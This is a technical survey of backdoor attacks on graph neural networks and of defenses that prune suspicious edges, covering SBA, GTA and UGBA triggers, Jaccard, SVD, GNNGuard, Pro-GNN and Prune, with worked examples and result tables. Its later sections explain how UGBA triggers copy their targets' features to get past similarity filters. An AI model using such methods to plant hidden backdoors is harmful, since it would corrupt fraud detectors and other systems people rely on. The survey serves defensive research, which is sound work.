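# Removing suspicious edges and nodes to defend graph neural networks against backdoors

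## How a graph backdoor works and how a defense is judged

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a graph. A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes, and each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words each paper uses. Researchers have applied GNNs to problems such as recommendation, drug discovery and fraud detection.

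A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants in a graph neural network through its training. Usually, the attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to a few training nodes and labels those nodes with a chosen target class. A model trained on this graph classifies ordinary nodes about as well as it otherwise would, but it assigns the target class to nearly any node that carries the trigger. One defense, called structure purification, deletes or down-weights edges and nodes that look malicious before or during training. This approach is appealing because most graph triggers depend on an edge that the attacker had to add, and a defender who finds that edge can delete it.

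The attack paper *BadImplant* (2026) notes that most research on graph backdoors concerns node classification. In this task, the data is one large graph with labels for some of its nodes, and the model has to label the others. The alternative is graph classification, where the data is a collection of small graphs, such as molecules, and the model assigns one label to each graph.

### Message passing and homophily

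Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard model in this literature. A GCN works by message passing: each layer replaces a node's vector with a weighted sum of that vector and the vectors of its neighbors. For all nodes at once, one layer is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

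Here $H^{(l)}$ has one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is the table of input features. $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix $A$ (1 where two nodes share an edge, 0 elsewhere) plus the identity matrix, which links every node to itself and so keeps its own features in the sum. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of neighbors plus one. Training adjusts only the weights $W^{(l)}$. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity, for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero. For a single node $i$ the same layer is

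$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Bigg(\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{h_j^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\Bigg),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbors of $i$ and $\tilde d_i$ is its entry in $\tilde D$. Kipf and Welling used two layers, so the prediction for a node depends on nodes up to two edges away and on nothing beyond them.

Summing over neighbors tends to help because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features or the same label. For example, papers mostly cite papers in their own area. Kipf and Welling pointed out that earlier methods built this assumption into the training objective, which they avoided because edges can carry information other than similarity. Homophily also matters to defenders because a trigger node stands out when its features are very different from its new neighbor's. The first purpose-built defense, in 2023, therefore cut edges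 between dissimilar nodes.

One added edge can change a node's predicted class. Suppose each node has a single feature, and a model averages a node's value with its neighbors' values and classifies the node by the sign of the average. If a node and its three neighbors each have the value −1, the average is −1 and the model puts the node in the negative class. An attacker then connects the node to a trigger node with the value +9. The sum over the five nodes is −4 + 9 = 5, so the average is +1 and the class flips to positive. Removing that edge returns the average to −1 and restores the original class.

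The GCN's weights favor the attacker slightly more. If each honest neighbor has four links, its weight in the sum is $1/\sqrt{5\cdot 5} = 0.2$, the same as in the plain average. A trigger node with no other links gets $1/\sqrt{5\cdot 2} \approx 0.32$, and the total is about +2. Nodes with many neighbors are harder to flip, though. Under plain averaging, a node with $k$ neighbors at −1 flips only if the trigger's value is above $k+1$.

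### Planting the backdoor

The toy model has a fixed rule, and the attacker only exploits it. In a backdoor attack the attacker also shapes the rule. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, set out the general procedure:

1. The attacker chooses which training nodes to poison. The early attacks chose at random.
2. To each of them the attacker attaches a trigger, typically a few new nodes with features of the attacker's choosing. The edge between the trigger and the poisoned node is the attachment edge.
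3. The attacker labels every poisoned node with the target class. (Xu and Picek proposed a variant in 2022 that leaves the labels alone.)
4. The victim trains a model on the graph. The poisoned nodes may have little in common besides the trigger and the label, so fitting their labels drives the weights toward a rule that ties one to the other.
5. Later the attacker attaches a trigger to whatever new node should receive the target class.

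On a social network, the new nodes could be fake accounts that link themselves to real users. Dai and colleagues add that platforms often collect labels for malicious users from other users' reports, so false labels are also easy to introduce.

In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) measured how much poisoning the training data and adding the trigger at test time each contribute to an attack on whole-graph classification. In one task, each graph was the circle of contacts around a Twitter user, and the model had to tell fake users from genuine ones, with "genuine" as the target class. A clean model classified 19 percent of the fake users as genuine. Poisoning the training data alone raised this to 28 percent, adding the trigger only at test time raised it to 24 percent, and doing both raised it to 82 percent.

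That result supports cleaning the training graph, because a model that has never trained on the trigger mostly ignores it. The support is weaker on their third dataset, which covers scientific collaborations, where the test-time trigger alone raised the figure from 25 to 52 percent. They attribute this to the clean model's errors, which tended toward the target class because it had the most training graphs.

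### What the attacker and the defender know

In the threat model of Dai and colleagues, the attacker sees the training data and can add triggers and labels to it, up to a limit on the number of poisoned nodes and on the size of each trigger. The attacker does not know the victim's model, not even its architecture, and so develops triggers against a stand-in, a surrogate GCN. Links and features of existing nodes are off limits, on the argument that real users control those. (Attacks of 2025 and 2026 with feature triggers drop this restriction and add no edges at all.)

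The defender holds the poisoned graph and trains the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, assume that the defender does not know which nodes are poisoned or which class is the target. After training, the defender has to classify the nodes of a second graph, which the model has never seen and in which some nodes carry triggers. They write the defender's aim as

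$$\min_f \sum_{v_i \in \mathcal{V}_{UC}} \ell\big(f(v_i), y_i\big) \;-\; \sum_{v_j \in \mathcal{V}_{UB}} \ell\big(f(\tilde v_j), y_t\big),$$

where $\mathcal{V}_{UC}$ holds the clean nodes of the unseen graph, $\mathcal{V}_{UB}$ the triggered ones, $\tilde v_j$ is node $v_j$ with its trigger attached, $y_t$ is the target class and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The first sum is small when the model labels clean nodes correctly. The second, because of the minus sign, rewards the model for keeping triggered nodes away from the target class.

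Attack success rate does not measure whether the model classifies triggered nodes correctly, so a node that ends up in a third, equally wrong class counts as a success for the defense. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) criticizes earlier defenses on this point and argues that a defense should instead restore the label the node would have received without the attack. That seems the better goal, because replacing one wrong label with another does little for the user of a fraud detector.

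Other papers change what the defender knows or must do. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), the defender starts with equally little knowledge but must identify the target class, the poisoned nodes and the trigger nodes as well as neutralize the backdoor. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) gives the defender a small amount of data known to be clean. This is an advantage, so a direct comparison with defenders who lack such data would be unfair.

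All of this applies only when the defender trains the model, because someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor has no poisoned graph to clean.

### The first two attacks: SBA and GTA

Two groups released preprints describing graph backdoor attacks in June 2020, and both claimed to be the first. Defenders of node classifiers have mostly faced adapted versions of these attacks, which differ a good deal from the originals.

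The subgraph-based attack (SBA) of Zhang and colleagues targets GNNs that classify whole graphs. The attacker picks some nodes of a training graph at random and replaces the links among them with those of a random subgraph, which joins each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. By default, the trigger had 20 percent as many nodes as the average graph, or 13 nodes on the Twitter data, and the attacker poisoned 5 percent of the training graphs. On Twitter, the attack success rate was 0.82 with one fixed trigger and 0.81 with a new random subgraph each time. The rates may be close because random subgraphs of equal size and density are hard for a GNN to distinguish.

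This version adds no new nodes to the graph, so it has no attachment edge to remove. Detaching the trigger might not help anyway, because a GNN labels a whole graph by pooling the vectors of all its nodes, including those in disconnected pieces. In node classification, a detached trigger can't influence the target node, so removing edges is a much more natural defense.

Dai and colleagues adapted SBA to node classification by having it add nodes to the graph. SBA-Samp attaches the same fixed subgraph to every poisoned node. The links inside the subgraph are random, and its node features are copied at random from the training graph. SBA-Gen instead draws the features from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of real nodes' features.

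The Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA) in *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator to make a different trigger for each input. For each node in the subgraph that the trigger will replace, an attention network encodes the node and its surroundings. One function then links two trigger nodes if their encodings, after a learned transformation, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and another turns each encoding into the features of a trigger node. Training alternates between updating the model so that its outputs on clean graphs move toward those of the original, backdoor-free model, and updating the generator so that triggered graphs resemble graphs of the target class in the model's internal representation.

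In the original GTA attack, the attacker supplies a tampered pre-trained model, which the victim then adapts to their own task. Xi and colleagues reported success rates of at least 91.4 percent on whole graphs. On node classification, GTA succeeded 89.7 percent of the time on a network of Bitcoin transactions and 69.1 percent on a network of Facebook pages, while clean accuracy dropped by 0.9 and 2.4 percentage points, respectively. These node classification rates cover all unlabeled nodes within reach of a planted subgraph, and later papers measure success differently.

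In the adapted GTA, the attacker poisons randomly chosen nodes and the generator builds a trigger for each. The generator is trained only to make the attack succeed, so its triggers don't have to look ordinary. The first defenses targeted this weakness.

Dai and colleagues tested the three attacks on an undefended GraphSage model (another common GNN), using OGB-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes. The table shows each attack's success rate in percent for different numbers of poisoned nodes.

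| Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 37.4 |
| 240 | 1.7 | 18.1 | 62.4 |
| 400 | 10.8 | 32.1 | 72.4 |
| 800 | 34.5 | 54.3 | 82.7 |
| 2,400 | 75.5 | 85.9 | 94.8 |

A learned trigger needs far fewer poisoned nodes. The SBA figures are best treated as rough, though, because a second table in the same paper gives different ones for supposedly the same settings. With 2,400 poisoned nodes, it lists SBA-Samp at 61.0 and SBA-Gen at 70.8, while GTA stays at 94.8.

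### The usual test

Two numbers measure how well a defense works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test nodes that the model assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test nodes that it classifies correctly. A low ASR is not enough on its own, because deleting every edge in the graph would disconnect every subgraph trigger but also remove whatever information the edges provided about clean nodes.

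Dai and colleagues set the protocol that later papers largely follow. They hold back a random 20 percent of the nodes as the unseen graph and train on the other 80 percent. They attach triggers to half of the unseen nodes to measure ASR and leave the other half clean to measure accuracy. A trigger has at most three nodes, and the target is class 0. They attack three architectures (GCN, GraphSage and GAT, which weights neighbors by learned attention) five times each and average the fifteen runs. In the 2024 defense paper, Zhang and colleagues also use an 80:20 split, attach triggers to half of the unseen nodes and limit each trigger to three nodes, but they run a GCN five times and poison more nodes.

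Studies repeatedly use the same four graphs. In the table, accuracy is the percentage that Dai and colleagues measured with no attack or defense. The last two columns give the number of poisoned nodes in their 2023 paper and the 2024 one.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Accuracy | Poisoned, 2023 | Poisoned, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 83.09 | 10 | 40 |
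| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 84.86 | 40 | 160 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 500 | 7 | 46.40 | 80 | 160 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 65.50 | 160 | 565 |

(Both backdoor papers print 1,443 features for Cora. Kipf and Welling have 1,433, and the other figure is probably a slip that one paper took over from the other.)

Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv are citation graphs whose classes are research areas. In Flickr, nodes are images, and an edge links two images that share, for example, a location, a gallery or comments by the same user. Zhang and colleagues group Flickr with the heterophilous graphs, where linked nodes often differ. Dissimilarity between linked nodes is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor there.

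The poisoned nodes are a tiny share of each graph (160 of 169,343 on OGB-arxiv in the 2023 setting) but a larger share of the labeled nodes the model trains on. Dai and colleagues label only 10 percent of the nodes for training. On Cora that gives between 200 and 300 correct labels, so 10 false ones are a noticeable share and 40 would be a large one.

GTA does well on this test against undefended models. Dai and colleagues report an average ASR of 90.25 percent on Cora, 86.64 on Pubmed, 88.64 on Flickr and 75.01 on OGB-arxiv, with clean accuracy within a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. Some results vary widely between runs. On Cora, GTA succeeds about 99 percent of the time against GCN and GraphSage, but its average against GAT is 72.3 percent with a standard deviation of 27.7 over five runs, which makes that average imprecise.

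Small differences in ASR on Cora are also weak evidence. About 270 of its nodes carry triggers at test time, so one node changes a run's ASR by roughly 0.37 percentage points.

A model that ignores triggers completely can still have an ASR above zero if the test includes nodes whose true label is already the target class. It would still assign those nodes to that class, and they would be around one node in seven if seven classes were equally common. In the SBA paper, Zhang and colleagues put triggers only on test graphs whose true label was not the target class. Dai and colleagues mention no such exclusion in their protocol.

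On Flickr, both forms of SBA have an ASR of 0.00 with no defense, so an ASR of zero against SBA on that graph is not evidence that a defense works.

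## 2019 to 2022: edge removal as a defense against structural attacks

Researchers developed edge deletion to defend graph neural networks against structural attacks, before anyone had published a graph backdoor. In a structural attack, the attacker adds or removes edges, without using a trigger or false labels, so that a model trained on the changed graph makes more mistakes.

Most early defense papers tested against the same two attacks. Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, changes a few edges, and optionally some features, to make the model misclassify one chosen node. Metattack, also by Zügner, lowers accuracy across the whole graph, and defenders usually tested against it with up to a quarter of all edges changed.

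### Jaccard filtering

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* that such attacks mostly added edges, which tended to link the target to nodes with different features and labels. Adding an edge can alter every number in the sum that a GCN computes, while changing a feature alters only one. In one example, Nettack could change both edges and features around a target node with three links. It removed a link to a somewhat similar node, added links to two nodes that shared no features with the target, and changed no features.

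Their first defense made the edge weights trainable. After an attack, an ordinary GCN misclassified the target node with a confidence of 0.998, but a GCN with trainable edge weights classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Training had given low weights to most of the edges between dissimilar nodes. Wu and colleagues reasoned that they could skip the extra training and delete those edges beforehand. For nodes with yes-or-no features, they measured similarity with the Jaccard score

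$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of features that both nodes have, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the features that only one of them has. For instance, two papers that each use ten of the listed words and share two of them score 2/18, or about 0.11. In the experiments, the filter deleted only edges with a score of exactly zero.

The filter worked well against attacks that were not designed to evade it. Wu and colleagues ran four attacks on 40 nodes in each of two citation graphs. The undefended model classified at most 5 percent of these nodes correctly, compared with 60 to 82.5 percent with the filter. Clean accuracy went from 80.9 to 80.7 percent on Cora-ML and from 69.5 to 69.6 percent on Citeseer, although these averages leave out low-scoring runs. The filter's obvious weakness is that, with a threshold of zero, it keeps any edge between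 nodes that share even one word.

### Low-rank approximation

The next method ignores similarity and looks at the adjacency matrix as a whole. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight called its singular value. Keeping only the $r$ patterns with the largest weights gives the rank-$r$ approximation

$$A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

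The largest patterns tend to capture broad structure, such as communities, and the smaller ones add local detail. In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues found that Nettack mostly disturbs the small singular values. The changes all involve one node, so they form a star, and the largest singular value of a star with $n$ edges is $\sqrt{n}$. Nettack makes $d+2$ changes to a node with $d$ links, so for a node with seven links this value is 3. They argue that the approximation discards the attack if $\sigma_r$ is larger than this. The rare nodes with very many links get less protection.

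The defense replaces both the adjacency matrix and the feature matrix with rank-10 approximations and retrains the GCN. On Citeseer, this raised the share of attacked nodes that the model classified correctly from 2 to 64 percent. With no attack, it lowered the share of nodes classified correctly from 83 to 80 percent on Citeseer, from 82 to 76 on Cora-ML and from 90 to 84 on a network of political blogs.

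Entezari and colleagues then designed LowBlow, an attack on their own defense. It shifts Nettack's changes into the large patterns, and it cut the defended model's score on Citeseer from 64 to 31 percent. However, it changed the most connected nodes enough for a statistical test to detect. When they allowed only changes that preserve the distribution of links per node, the attack's changes moved back into the small patterns. They concluded that their defense handles any unnoticeable attack.

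That conclusion looks too optimistic. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) tests adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defense, and reports that they "catastrophically break" the low-rank method.

### GNNGuard

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, moved the similarity check inside the model. Each layer compares the current vectors of two linked nodes by cosine similarity,

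$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\lVert h_u\rVert\,\lVert h_v\rVert},$$

and turns the similarities into weights. If node $u$ has $n$ neighbors with nonzero similarity, then neighbor $v$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w \in N(u)} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1},$$

and $u$ itself gets $1/(n+1)$. Suppose a node has three neighbors with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Their weights are about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.05, and the node's own weight is 0.25. In a plain average the dissimilar neighbor would have counted for 0.25 as well.

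Each edge gets two weights, one from each end. A small learned function combines them into a score, and the layer drops the edge if the score falls below a threshold. The layer then mixes the remaining weights with those of the previous layer, so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly between layers.

Under Nettack on Cora, a plain GCN classified 25.0 percent of the targets correctly. Jaccard filtering raised this to 52.5 percent, SVD to 47.5 and GNNGuard to 70.5. On OGB-arxiv, GNNGuard reached only 42.5 percent, and 35.0 without its pruning step. Zhang and Zitnik describe the defended accuracy as comparable to accuracy with no attack, which they list as 82.6 percent on Cora. That comparison is doubtful because the model had classified all 40 target nodes correctly before the attack. Accuracy on those nodes without an attack should be close to 100 percent, and 82.6 looks like accuracy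 on ordinary test nodes.

The GNNGuard paper also tests the defense on graphs where linked nodes have different labels. For these graphs, GNNGuard compares nodes' structural roles by counting the small patterns, such as triangles and stars, around each node. On synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes, this raised a GCN's accuracy under attack from 38.5 to 71.5 percent. However, the defender has to know which kind of similarity the graph follows, and the labels in the synthetic graphs were defined by these same structural roles.

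Adaptive attackers adjusted to the similarity checks in both GNNGuard and Jaccard filtering. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* found that attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features. Attacks on Jaccard filtering still joined nodes of different classes about as often as attacks on a plain GCN did. Backdoor attackers later took a similar approach, using triggers that copy the features of their targets.

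### Pro-GNN

A filter that runs before training can't tell whether an edge is useful for the task. As the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) points out, it may remove normal edges by mistake. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, proposed Pro-GNN, which learns a cleaned adjacency matrix $S$ and the model's weights $\theta$ together by minimizing

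$$\lVert A-S\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert S\rVert_1 + \beta\lVert S\rVert_* + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^T \hat L X) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{GNN}(\theta, S, X, \mathcal{Y}_L).$$

The first term keeps $S$ close to the observed graph $A$. The $\alpha$ term favors few edges, and the $\beta$ term, the sum of the singular values of $S$, favors low rank. The $\lambda$ term penalizes edges between nodes with different features, where $X$ holds the features and $\hat L$ is a matrix computed from $S$. The last term is the classification loss on the training labels $\mathcal{Y}_L$.

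Training starts from $S = A$ and alternates between the graph and the model:

1. Take a gradient step on $S$ for the terms other than the sparsity and rank penalties.
2. Subtract a constant from every singular value of $S$ and set any negative result to zero.
3. Shrink every entry of $S$ toward zero in the same way.
4. Make $S$ symmetric and force its entries into the range from 0 to 1.
5. Train the GNN on the new $S$ for a few steps.

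Jin and colleagues compared Pro-GNN with the two earlier filters under metattack. The table gives accuracy in percent. The model in the last column uses no edges and classifies each node by its own features.

| Graph | Edges changed | Plain GCN | Jaccard | SVD | Pro-GNN | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0% | 83.50 | 82.05 | 80.63 | 82.98 | – |
| Cora | 25% | 47.53 | 60.82 | 52.06 | 69.72 | 62.12 |
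| Citeseer | 0% | 71.96 | 72.10 | 70.65 | 73.28 | – |
| Citeseer | 25% | 56.94 | 59.89 | 57.18 | 68.95 | 63.75 |
| Pubmed | 0% | 87.19 | 87.06 | 83.44 | 87.26 | – |
| Pubmed | 25% | 75.50 | 83.66 | 82.72 | 86.76 | 84.14 |

At the highest attack rate, discarding the whole graph beats both Jaccard filtering and SVD on all three datasets. Only Pro-GNN benefits from the remaining edges. Zhang and Zitnik report 72.9 percent for GNNGuard on Cora at the same attack rate, but their undefended GCN scored 53.1 percent rather than 47.5, so we can't tell from the two papers which defense is better.

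Pro-GNN also requires a lot of computation because it decomposes a matrix with one row and one column per node every time it updates the graph. Jin and colleagues tested it on nothing larger than Pubmed. For OGB-arxiv, the full matrix would have almost 29 billion entries.

### What changes with a backdoor

None of the four methods accounts for false training labels. This is a particular problem for Pro-GNN, because its classification loss rewards keeping any edge that helps the model fit the labels. If a poisoned node has a false label that the model can fit only by using the trigger, the loss rewards keeping the edge that attaches the trigger to the node. Jin and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't change node features, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the features of the trigger nodes.

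A defense also has to handle the unseen nodes that carry triggers at test time. A Jaccard or cosine filter can run again on those nodes, since it needs no labels. Pro-GNN's matrix $S$ covers only the nodes in the training graph, so the defender would have to learn a new matrix.

Metattack lowers a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.5 to 47.5 percent, but a backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, so average accuracy doesn't reveal it. This also makes the defenses harder to tune. Jin and colleagues chose the Jaccard threshold and the SVD rank by performance on validation nodes. With a backdoor, those nodes may score about the same whether or not the filter removes the trigger, so tuning this way would tend to favor light pruning.

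A backdoor also involves far fewer malicious edges. Changing a quarter of the edges in Cora affects about 1,270 edges, while ten poisoned nodes with three-node triggers add at most 40, ten of them attachment edges. An accuracy gain against metattack is therefore weak evidence that a method would find a backdoor.

### Random edge dropping as a vote

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the SBA attack on whole-graph classifiers, tested two defenses against it. One searched each graph for an unusually dense subgraph and removed its edges. Even with the number of trigger nodes as input, the search found the trigger in only 13 percent of the Bitcoin graphs, 5 percent of the Twitter graphs and 2 percent of the collaboration graphs. On Twitter, the attack success rate was still 0.77 after the removal, and clean accuracy had fallen to 0.58.

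The other defense was randomized smoothing, which replaces a model's single prediction with a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the input. Zhang and colleagues used a version called randomized subsampling. They made 100 copies of each test graph. In each copy, they kept a random 10 percent of the node pairs as they were and removed any edges between the other pairs. The model classified every copy, and the most common label became the prediction. A small trigger should be missing from most copies.

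This gives a mathematical guarantee for small triggers. Suppose a graph has $s$ node pairs, each copy keeps $z$ of them, and the trigger changes $R$ of them. The probability that a copy avoids every changed pair is

$$q = \binom{s-R}{z}\Big/\binom{s}{z}.$$

The trigger can't affect those copies. If the winning label has a vote share of at least $p$ without the trigger, it has at least $p-(1-q)$ with the trigger, so it keeps its majority as long as $q > 1.5 - p$.

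With 10 percent of pairs kept, $q$ is roughly $0.9^R$. Even if all 100 copies agree, the lower bound on $p$ is only 0.933 at the method's 99.9 percent confidence level. The guarantee then requires $q$ above 0.567, which allows at most five changed pairs. A three-node trigger has three pairs and a four-node trigger has six, so the default setting can guarantee protection only against triggers of at most three nodes. The default 13-node trigger on Twitter has 78 pairs. Zhang and colleagues accordingly found that every certified trigger size on Twitter was below 10 percent of the average graph size.

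A vote can help even where the guarantee does not apply, because part of a trigger may not activate the backdoor. On Twitter, subsampling lowered ASR by 0.39 and clean accuracy by 0.02 when the trigger had 20 percent as many nodes as the average graph. At 30 percent, it lowered ASR by less than 0.01. Keeping more pairs per copy improved clean accuracy but preserved more of the trigger.

The model also had to train on thinned-out graphs. Without that training, ASR on Twitter was 0.97 and clean accuracy 0.43. With it, they were 0.35 and 0.69. (The 0.35 doesn't quite fit the reported drop of 0.39, since the undefended rate was 0.82.)

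GraphProt (2025) later classified whole graphs by a vote over subgraphs. Defenders working on node classification in 2024 and 2025 instead dropped edges at random to find the poisoned nodes.

### Later defenses against structural attacks

Research on structural attacks has continued alongside the backdoor literature. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) tested 24 combinations of language model and GNN against six structural attacks and three attacks on the text. In each combination, the language model turns the text attached to a node, such as a paper abstract, into a list of numbers (an embedding), which the GNN uses as the node's features. These models lost less accuracy than a baseline with simpler text features.

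Ma and colleagues also propose a purification method that uses the embeddings to clean the graph. They report that it makes the models substantially more robust, and that accuracy after cleaning sometimes exceeds accuracy on the unattacked graph. But the attacker in their study tries to lower accuracy, either on chosen nodes or overall, and uses no trigger. Their results are evidence that better text features help against structural attacks, but they don't show whether the same method would remove a backdoor.

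## 2023: cutting edges between dissimilar nodes, and triggers that copy their targets

The first similarity filter aimed at graph backdoors appeared in an attack paper. Dai and colleagues tried a simple filter, which they named Prune, on SBA and GTA to show that the triggers of both attacks were easy to find. Prune worked well, and they then designed an attack that gets past it, the Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack (UGBA).

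### Prune and Prune+LD

Prune closely resembles the Jaccard filter of 2019. It uses cosine similarity, though, so it also handles features that are not yes-or-no, such as the 128 numbers that describe each paper in OGB-arxiv. It also deletes a fixed share of the edges rather than only those whose endpoints have nothing in common. The procedure has four steps:

1. For every edge, compute the cosine similarity between the features of its two nodes.
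2. Find the cut-off that separates the lowest 10 percent of these similarities from the rest.
3. Delete every edge below the cut-off.
4. Train the GNN on the remaining graph.

Prune+LD (LD stands for "label discarding") also throws away the labels of the nodes that the deleted edges joined. Those nodes stay in the graph and still pass their features to their neighbors, but the model no longer trains on their labels. Prune+LD does this because a poisoned node keeps its false label after pruning removes its trigger, and the model would otherwise be trained to predict that label from the features of the node and its clean neighbors.

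The cut-off depends heavily on the graph. To remove about 10 percent of the edges, Dai and colleagues set it to roughly 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on Pubmed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. Two OGB-arxiv papers with a similarity of 0.75 therefore count as dissimilar.

Here is a small example with a cut-off of 0.5. A paper uses the first two of four listed words, so its features are (1,1,0,0). It cites a paper with the features (1,1,1,0). The similarity between them is

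$$\frac{1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 0}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.82,$$

and Prune keeps the edge. An attacker now attaches a trigger node with the features (0,0,1,1). It shares no words with the target, so the similarity is 0 and Prune deletes the attachment edge. That disconnects the whole trigger, however many nodes it has.

If the attacker instead uses a trigger node with the features (1,1,0,1), its similarity to the target is 0.82, the same as the honest neighbor's. Any cut-off that deletes the trigger's edge will also delete the honest neighbor's edge.

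Prune removes 10 percent of the edges whether or not the graph contains a backdoor, so most of the edges it deletes are legitimate. The OGB-arxiv training graph has around 750,000 edges, of which Prune deletes around 75,000. With four edges per trigger, 160 poisoned nodes add at most 640 trigger edges, so more than 99 percent of the deleted edges are legitimate.

Label discarding is even less selective. A node in that training graph has about eleven links on average. If the deleted edges were spread evenly, a node with eleven links would have a 69 percent chance ($1-0.9^{11}$) of losing at least one of them, and its label as well. The real share is probably lower because dissimilar edges tend to cluster around certain nodes. (Clean accuracy fell by only one or two points in the OGB-arxiv test below.)

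### Pruning against SBA and GTA

Dai and colleagues first tested the two filters with a GraphSage model on OGB-arxiv, using 2,400 poisoned nodes and triggers of up to three nodes. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Defense | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 70.8 | 94.8 |
| Prune | 8.9 | 31.2 | 1.4 |
| Prune+LD | 3.2 | 15.3 | 0.04 |

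GTA is the strongest of the three attacks when no defense is used, but the weakest when there is one. Its training does not push the trigger nodes to resemble their targets. In a histogram of edge similarities on OGB-arxiv, the edges around GTA's trigger nodes have low values, far below those of most clean edges.

SBA-Gen keeps almost half of its success rate under Prune. The 10 percent limit can't explain this, because 2,400 triggers have at most 9,600 edges, few enough for Prune to delete them all. The false labels alone don't explain it either, because GTA used just as many and its success rate fell to 1.4 percent.

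Many of SBA-Gen's trigger edges therefore probably scored above the cut-off. That would fit the attack's design, which bases trigger features on the statistics of real nodes. A vector near the average of all papers is likely to be fairly similar to many of them. So a crude trigger that resembles real nodes survived better than an optimized one that doesn't.

The main experiments used far fewer poisoned nodes, from 10 on Cora to 160 on OGB-arxiv. Each figure below is the success rate under Prune, averaged over GCN, GraphSage and GAT.

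| Graph | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 16.70 | 19.56 | 17.63 |
| Pubmed | 22.10 | 22.13 | 28.10 |
| Flickr | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The attacks on Cora and Pubmed differ greatly in strength, but end up at nearly the same rate under pruning, so the filter may have worked better than it first appears. With Prune+LD on Pubmed, the three rates are 21.56, 22.06 and 22.00 percent. In a separate test on Pubmed, the rate for a fourth attack, GBAST, which picks nodes to poison by how central they are in the graph, fell from 55.1 to 21.3 percent.

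The close agreement around 22 percent probably reflects the share of Pubmed test nodes that the model assigns to class 0 with or without a trigger, many of them correctly. Partly active triggers would be unlikely to produce such similar figures. If so, Prune+LD removed all four backdoors almost completely, and plain Prune clearly fell short only against GTA on Pubmed, at 28.10 percent.

### How UGBA builds its triggers

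UGBA keeps GTA's approach of learning a separate trigger for each target. It adds the requirement that every edge the attacker creates must join similar nodes. Let $\mathcal{E}_B^i$ be the set of edges that come with the trigger for node $v_i$, meaning the attachment edge and all edges inside the trigger. The similarity constraint is

$$\min_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{E}_B^i} \mathrm{sim}(u,v) \ge T,$$

where sim is cosine similarity and the attacker chooses the threshold $T$. One dissimilar edge is enough to break the constraint, since it applies to the minimum.

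A trigger node can resemble its target and still carry a signal. In the earlier example, the average of the target and its honest neighbor is (1, 1, 0.5, 0). Adding the trigger node (1, 1, 0, 1) changes the average to (1, 1, 0.33, 0.33). A model can learn to associate the fourth number's increase from 0 to 0.33 with the target class.

More generally, if a vector's cosine similarity to the target's features is $T$, its component at right angles to them is $\sqrt{1-T^2}$ times as long as the vector. This factor is 0.87 for $T=0.5$ and still 0.6 for $T=0.8$, so even a high threshold leaves the attacker a lot of freedom to vary the trigger's features.

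Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the feature vectors. A trigger node with the features (10,10,0,10) has the same similarity of 0.82, but it raises the fourth number in the average to 3.3. A value of 10 would look odd in a graph where every feature is zero or one, but the constraint allows it.

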